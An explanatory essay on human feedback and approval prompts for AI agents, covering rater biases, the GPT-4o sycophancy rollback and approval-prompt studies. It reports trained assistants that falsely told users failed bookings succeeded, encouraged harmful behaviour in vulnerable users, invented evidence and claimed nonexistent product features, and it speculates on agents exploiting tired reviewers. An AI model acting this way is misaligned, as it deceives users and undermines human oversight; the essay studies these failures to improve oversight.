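Raters agree most about faults that are easy to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers mark different kinds of error in AI-written text for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request but 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Refusals also lowered an answer's overall score far more than factual errors did.

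A confident tone made factual errors harder for crowdworkers to notice. Hosking and colleagues told models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error checks with their own on a sample of the answers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may partly be because good answers tend to sound confident.

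Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model with rewards based on upvotes from a question-and-answer site. The model's answers became longer and worse. But developers can easily measure length. Meta checked that its model for predicting hearts had little preference for long messages, and training on its predictions changed message length by only about 2%.

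The bias towards agreement is harder to measure, since agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features and tested which features predicted the answers crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

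Sharma and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that corrected a misconception and one that defended it persuasively. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging someone else's misconception, and a user who held it might be harder to convince. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse, scoring the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

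More recent evidence suggests that the bias is modest and depends on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues had studied; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors who type their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

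| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Lead for agreement when a user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

When one answer in a pair was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. The 23-point lead in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, as people there were often voting on answers to their own moral claims. When the stakes were high, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it less. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, which could explain some of the contrast between users and raters,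 but the contrast is what one would expect if people judge other people's mistakes more dispassionately than their own.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges that rewarded those values. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model whose judges played them down.

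### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

To test training a chatbot on real users' reactions, Han and colleagues at Meta built a model to predict which messages would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts the most weight, users gave 28% more of them, or about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a smaller weight, hearts rose by about 10% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

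Hearts contain some information about satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active in the second week. But the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it penalised justified refusals because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

Rewarding heart reactions also rewarded goodbyes. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of such messages rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in every message. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas Composer's reward had led Composer to ask needless ones. The same habit can therefore grow or shrink depending on which reaction a company counts.

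### Training that made errors harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers tested two reward models on the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. They had too few human judgements to train one for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

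People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The ten evaluators for the programming task were students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
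|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators' acceptance rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong programs that evaluators rejected fell from 70% to 52%. With the second reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

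Inattention doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained models' work, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people either. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

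The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented evidence that evaluators found believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program was easy for evaluators to recognize as wrong.

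The models were small by current standards, and more time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. The programming result also came from a reward that imitated human checking, not from human ratings. Even so, the study is direct evidence that training a model can raise the error rates of the people evaluating it, whereas most earlier evidence on errors a model can exploit came from automatic checkers.

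### A booking agent that hid its failures

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the assistant to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

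In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

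In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as drinking, gambling or violent urges. When all of them gave good ratings to responses that encouraged the behaviour, the assistant learned to encourage it. Williams and colleagues then had only some users rate responses this way, and gave those users profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still do this when the profiles didn't describe these users as gullible.

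Harm that affects so few users is easy to miss. If a developer reads 100 random conversations from such a population, there is about a 13% chance that none involves a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either, because the trained assistant often scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies, with mixed results:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.
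- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

The experiment shows what training can do with this kind of feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real people give it. The researchers call another of their settings unrealistic. In that setting, users enjoyed a harmful choice and then rated the assistant more highly. The booking case is the most convincing because it doesn't require a gullible user. Almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their flight is booked, until they found out that it wasn't.

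The experiment also suggests an advantage of paid raters over users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages, so the model can adapt to each user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model after adding a reward based on users' ratings. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

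The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

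Two days after the release, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, 28 April. It has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when its metrics look good.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post isolates the effect of the thumbs-based reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

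The episode gives clearer evidence about testing. Among other things, the user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating used to train the update. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer but provided a more independent check. OpenAI recognised the problem within days partly because users can see flattery in the conversation itself, unlike a failed booking or a colleague's missing branch.

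### Rating the answer after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the timing of feedback causes part of the problem. A user who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice affects that prediction. A model can therefore raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, a method they call hindsight simulation.

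They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant can see the features of three products while the customer can't. Liang and colleagues score each decision as follows:

- If the customer buys nothing, the score is 0.
- If the product lacks the required feature, the score is −1.
- If the product has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

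In training, a language model played the customer and chose between two versions of the assistant's service. One assistant trained on judgements the customer made immediately after deciding what to buy, and the other on judgements made after the customer learned whether the purchase met its requirement. The first assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have, and customers' ratings rose while the score for their decisions fell.

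Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants and rate them from 1 to 5, before and after learning how the purchase turned out. People who had bought something could then return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
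| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution and the simulator treats the claim as true, the assistant is rewarded for the error. General errors in the simulator's information about televisions don't reward the assistant for misleading the customer.

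The shopping test was an easy case for this method. A language model provided all the training feedback, the people in the study saw prewritten answers, and the outcome was a single fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would be harder to simulate. People who didn't buy anything also got no new information before their second rating, much as someone who refuses an agent's action doesn't see what it would have done.

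Waiting for real outcomes also has limits, because people may never connect a bad result to the advice or report it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. In about 0.018% of them, users had acted on the AI's guidance in a way that appeared to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true share is probably higher, since many people wouldn't return to the chat to say so. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI supported still held those beliefs, so they might well have given another thumbs up if asked for a later rating.

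### What carries over to approval prompts

An approval is always an immediate judgement: the user gives it before the action runs and so has to predict the result, often from a description the agent wrote. If a company rewarded agents for approvals, an agent could gain by making users too optimistic, as the shopping assistant did.

Many approval prompts also show the command itself, which the user can check. The programming study suggests that this protects users only partially. Its evaluators had the whole program, ten minutes to test it and up to $9 for a correct judgement, but training the model still made them accept more wrong programs. Most people spend far less than ten minutes on an approval prompt. An agent writes its commands as well as its descriptions, so training on approvals could favour commands that are hard to read.

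A coding agent also sees its user's instructions, comments and refusals, and could learn from them which users approve almost anything. It might then ask careful users to approve narrow, well-explained actions and send riskier requests to less careful users. Nobody has shown this with real approvals, but the simulated assistant learned from similar information to treat users differently.

The rater studies apply only partly to users approving an agent's actions, because users have more at stake in their own projects, and know more about them, than hired raters do. The bias towards agreeable answers may matter less for a bare command than for advice about someone's beliefs, but an agent could still exploit it by presenting an unrequested action as exactly what the user asked for.

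Hindsight feedback would suit some agent actions. A developer could run a code change on a copy of the project and show the rater which tests failed before asking for a judgement. Hindsight feedback would help less with the branch deletion, because the developer can't tell from a copy whether a colleague still needs `tax-2025`.

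## Which approval designs get better answers

Some approval prompts help people judge an action much more than others. In the most direct comparison, a November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the agent's user had set.

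### Four prompts for the same actions

The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some were 12 steps long. Reviewers could see some violations in the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Other violations depended on what the agent had done earlier, such as the report file that contained full invoice data.

The designs gave reviewers different information:

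- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact instructions that the tool would receive.
- The log added the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The summary contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's effect. It quoted the restriction, stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, and highlighted the events behind that statement. It left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

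| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt, and the summary cut them by another 8.3 points. The summary's gain is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The summary made no difference to violations that depended on several steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 with either design.

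With only 20 people per design, even the larger differences are imprecise. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analyses in advance. They also gave reviewers correct summaries, but in a separate test, the software that would write these summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It wouldn't help a reviewer catch the rest.

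The better prompts also take more time. Reviewers spent about 17 seconds longer on each action with the summary than with the conventional prompt, and approved 31 fewer of every 100 unsafe actions. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers spend about 15 extra hours for each additional unsafe action they stop, and they also refuse some more safe actions. If one in 20 is unsafe, they spend about 18 extra minutes. A detailed summary therefore makes sense for the few actions that already look risky, but probably not for every command.

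None of the experiments in this section trained a model on the reviewers' answers, so we can only infer how useful those answers would be as training data. With the summary, reviewers approved safe actions 61.7 percentage points more often than unsafe ones, compared with 36.7 points for the conventional prompt and an estimated 10.6 points for Anthropic's testers. Correcting for wrong clicks would multiply the variance of an estimate by about 2.6 with the summary and 7.4 with the conventional prompt, compared with 89 for the testers. If these rates held up in ordinary use, an equally precise estimate would need far less data with either prompt than with the testers' answers. The summary's catch rate of 75.8% is also just above the 75% needed to stop the illustrative Tab reward from encouraging dangerous proposals.

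The summary mainly makes approvals more reliable. If 1% of all actions are unsafe, an action approved through the conventional prompt has a 0.60% chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.28% for one approved through the summary. A refused action has about a 5% chance of being unsafe with either design, because people who saw the summary refused more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones.

### Faster checking and false confidence

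A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a web-browsing agent's work. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using both this design and a standard record of the agent's steps.

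Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the standard one. With the new design, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly spot a wrong answer, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study was so small that the speed gain could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance might produce.

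Green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The new design ticked off any requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even when the record was wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. Hossain and colleagues avoided both problems with a summary that took its facts from a separate record of what the tools did and gave no verdict. Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with this summary than with a log.

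These results suggest that asking users how sure they are would be a poor way to decide which approvals to trust in training. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people who supervised agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Many ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. A training system that gave extra weight to approvals from active or confident users would therefore overvalue some of them.

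### Why catch rates range from 14% to 76%

The studies differ in so many ways that their catch rates don't rank the designs.

| Study and design | Reviewers | Share of prompts that reviewers should refuse | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
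| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary | 20 volunteers | 50% | 75.8% |

Session length explains little of the gap. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, while people in the other studies did far better over 12 or 18 prompts. Expertise doesn't explain it either. The professional testers did worst, and their expertise couldn't help if they didn't read the commands.

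Rarity is a better explanation. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, while people who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 8.3% of safe actions. If those people could tell safe from unsafe actions equally well but refused only 3% of the safe ones, their catch rate would fall from 45% to about 27%, according to a rough estimate from signal detection formulas. With the summary, it would fall from 76% to about 46%. Greater reluctance to refuse could therefore account for more than half of the gap in catch rate between people who saw the conventional prompt and Anthropic's testers.

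The reviewers' task probably explains much of the rest. Hossain and colleagues asked people to review actions, whereas Anthropic's testers, who thought they were in a coding study, had work to finish, like most users of coding agents.

Wording matters too, since catch rates for the same kinds of action ranged from 45% to 76% depending on the prompt. But the planted commands in Anthropic's study were obviously dangerous, so better wording might have helped those testers less. The studies also differ in what they count as a miss. Yan counted a harmless call to the airport as a miss, and without it the catch rate under per-action approval would be 68%.

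Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with different shares of unsafe actions. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that better information helps people who are already looking for problems. It may help someone on their fiftieth routine prompt much less.

### Asking less often and at better times

One response to careless answers is to ask fewer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends requiring approval at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. But an agent's approval rate would be a poor measure of reliability, because an agent whose users approve requests carelessly would soon get more freedom.

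Fewer prompts don't always produce better answers. In Yan's study, automated review removed prompts only for necessary actions, so the share of prompts that involved overreach rose from 39% to 70%. Yet people blocked slightly less of the overreach than they did under per-action approval. The sessions were too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day. Fewer prompts also mean fewer training labels, so a developer gains only if the remaining answers are much more careful.

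Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should stop for a check. They first watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. People looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning if something was wrong, corrected the first mistake, and waited while the agent redid the work. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

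T(i, j) = time to check + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to find, correct and redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and T*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step k is correct. The program works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that take the least time overall. In the shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time. The chance of no error was 77% after two steps but only 34% after eight, so checking only at the end would usually mean going back.

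In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these checkpoints cut average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. For errors near the end, they made the task 4.5% slower.

The experiment measured time and did not test whether people refuse dangerous actions. The model also assumes that users recognise an error at a checkpoint and that the agent can redo the work. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. A checkpoint after the branch deletion comes too late, because the agent can't recreate a colleague's unfinished work. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

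Checkpoints could be useful for training because participants marked the first wrong step, which is more informative than a complaint about the whole session. Marking that step would also help with long sessions, where Cursor needed hints to single out a bad step. A developer could then compare the wrong step with its corrected version.

Plan approval also replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust agents appropriately. In their own studies, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related shortcut among experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would do what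 its plan said. A user can approve a sensible plan to remove stale branches and still lose `tax-2025`, so the deletion itself still needs to be checked.

A rejected plan and its replacement would form a training comparison much like those that paid raters make. The comparison would be more useful with the user's reason attached, because people reject plans for being slow or unnecessary as well as dangerous.

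### Reasons, edits and undo

Some designs change which answers users can give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three buttons, for approving, rejecting or modifying an action, and a coloured sign showing how easily the action can be undone. It also recommends that the agent wait if nobody answers. The guide doesn't test these recommendations.

A warning colour on prompts for irreversible actions could direct users' attention to the prompts that need it, as long as most prompts don't have that colour. It would be less useful if the agent chose the colour, since an agent trained on approvals could learn to mark risky actions green. The program that shows the prompt could instead set the colour from a fixed list of commands, but a deletion hidden inside a Python script would be hard to classify this way.

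A real undo helps more than a warning. For the branch clean-up, the agent could archive the branches for 30 days before deleting them. The user could then look at the list after answering, and the colleague would have time to notice that `tax-2025` was gone. Archiving uses some storage and delays the final clean-up, and a similar undo can't work for actions such as sending a message. An undo is also good training data because it comes after someone has seen the result, though the lack of an undo would still be weak evidence that the action was acceptable.

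Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. This would fix a common ambiguity, since a plain No looks the same whatever the user's reason. If the user means "not this branch", the agent should leave out `tax-2025` and continue. If they mean "never delete branches on the server", the agent should change every later plan. If they mean "I don't understand this command", they haven't objected to the action, and the agent should explain it better.

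Many users would skip typing a reason because it takes effort. A short list of reasons would probably get more answers, but if giving a reason makes refusing slower than approving, it could push users towards Yes. The program should block the action first and then offer the list as an optional step. Edits avoid much of this problem because users make them to get the work done, and the corrections show what they wanted. Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners but didn't test any of these options.

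### Making approval take effort

A design can also make people think before they answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In two ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In three others, they had to ask for the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

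When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs followed its advice and chose the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, and they found the right one 8% of the time. With the more demanding designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. The demanding designs helped on these questions, but people who worked without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the demanding designs did no better than the ordinary ones, perhaps because people also ignored some good advice.

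When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least. The gain in fully correct answers was larger among people who enjoy thinking hard. Each person answered only 26 questions, so the study can't show whether the effect would last through months of daily use. People seem particularly likely to start using a fixed delay to look at something else.

The version in which people decide first could work well for agents. Before showing the delete command, the program could ask the user how many branches they expect to lose. If the user says ten and the command matches 40, the program has caught a problem that both the user and the agent had missed. The answer would also be useful for training because it records what the user wanted before the agent's description could influence them. Users would quickly tire of these questions, though, so the program should save them for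 large or irreversible actions.

### A one-tap prompt that companies replaced

Login security has faced a similar problem. Many employers ask staff to confirm each login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee taps Yes, which security specialists call a fatigue attack. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try.

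Microsoft replaced the tap with number matching, where the user types a two-digit number from the login screen into the phone app. *Implementing Number Matching*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that users can't approve a request unless they can see the login screen. Sending more requests therefore gains an attacker very little. Weinert says that number matching, combined with showing where the login came from and which app it was for, eliminated fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customers. He doesn't give the size of those studies or separate the effects of the two changes.

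Microsoft later required number matching for these requests, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. UNC told its users in *Microsoft MFA verification process changing February 27 2023* (2023) that the change was meant to prevent accidental approvals.

Simple requests remained a problem elsewhere. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* examined 15,000 attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and found that users accepted 5% of the fraudulent requests. Like the testers who missed a dangerous command early in a session, most of the users who accepted one had received only a few requests, between one and five.

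People are much better at refusing fraudulent logins than dangerous commands. A login request is suspicious if the user isn't logging in, so they can judge it without understanding any technical details. A dangerous command arrives while the user is working with the agent and expects approval requests, so its timing doesn't make it suspicious.

The same difference limits how much number matching could help with agents. Number matching works because the attacker's victim doesn't have the number, but an agent's user always has the screen in front of them. Copying a code would prove that they had looked at the prompt, but not that they had understood it. It would be better to make them type something about the command's effect, such as the number of branches it will delete, though even that becomes mechanical if the answer is printed beside the box. Copied numbers could help a developer discard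 completely inattentive clicks from training data, but wouldn't identify the mistaken ones.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Airport security tests its screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who supervise agents. The program would occasionally plant a known error, and a reviewer who missed it might get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's study of testers used essentially this method, but only to measure their performance.

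Planted errors also make refusals more common, which might counteract the tendency to approve everything. But every planted prompt takes time from real work, and users may resent being tested or assume that any alarming command is a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that a score can stop being useful once people try to improve it.

This is probably the most valuable design for training, because it lets a developer estimate the catch rate needed to correct for wrong clicks. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. At one planted error in every 50 prompts, that is 5,000 prompts, so the method suits a team or a whole product better than an individual user. The estimate would be too high if the agent had learned to describe its dangerous actions more persuasively than the developer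 describes the planted ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that developers could detect that kind of learning by tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. This would directly test whether agents adapt their wording and timing to tired reviewers, which so far is only a prediction.

### Replacing the person who clicks

Auto mode makes most of these decisions for the user. It caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, but the evidence from real projects is weaker. In the comparison of flagged sessions, the share with serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

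The comparison has two problems. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including six harmful ones, but the safety systems flagged 95 sessions in manual mode and 250 in auto mode. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Randomly assigning modes to users willing to try either, and counting harm in all their sessions, would largely fix both problems.

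Automated reviewers benefit from better information too. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewing model more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On new attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software also did better with more information. Its detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 38% when it didn't have the user's restriction to compare against. When they used the software to block one agent's actions automatically, test runs with a harmful effect fell from 52 to six out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

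Mitchell and colleagues object to the general direction of such designs, arguing that supervising automation wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They say developers should give supporting human judgement as much importance as improving the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine handles by itself, the less practice its operator has when it fails. Auto mode fits this description quite well, because it returns control to the user after repeated blocks, when the work has become unusual. Anthropic also still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone who hasn't reviewed a command for weeks may be poorly prepared for either task.

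Their paper reviews existing research and lists proposals but doesn't test whether they work for agents. Some, such as breaks and rotating staff, suit an organisation with dedicated reviewers better than a programmer working alone. Asking people about every command is also hard to defend when they miss most of the obvious dangers. But the objection is persuasive for decisions that depend on what the user wants. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the necessary information isn't in the user's request, so even a perfect model couldn't work it out.

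The two approaches are compatible. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and send a person only the cases where it lacks evidence, along with a note of what is missing. In their tests, the monitor marked six of 120 violations and two of 120 harmless actions as uncertain. If 1% of actions were violations, those rates would produce about 170 prompts in 10,000 actions, of which five would concern violations. The user would face far fewer questions, and violations would be about three times as common among them as among all actions, but still rare enough for people to miss.

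Automated review could also produce many consistent training labels, since the reviewing model doesn't get tired. But an agent might learn whatever mistakes that model reliably makes, as agents have with flawed checkers of maths and code. Mitchell and colleagues would allow human approvals in training only if developers audit them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. The same condition would make sense for a model's approvals, with careful people checking a random sample of the actions it approved.
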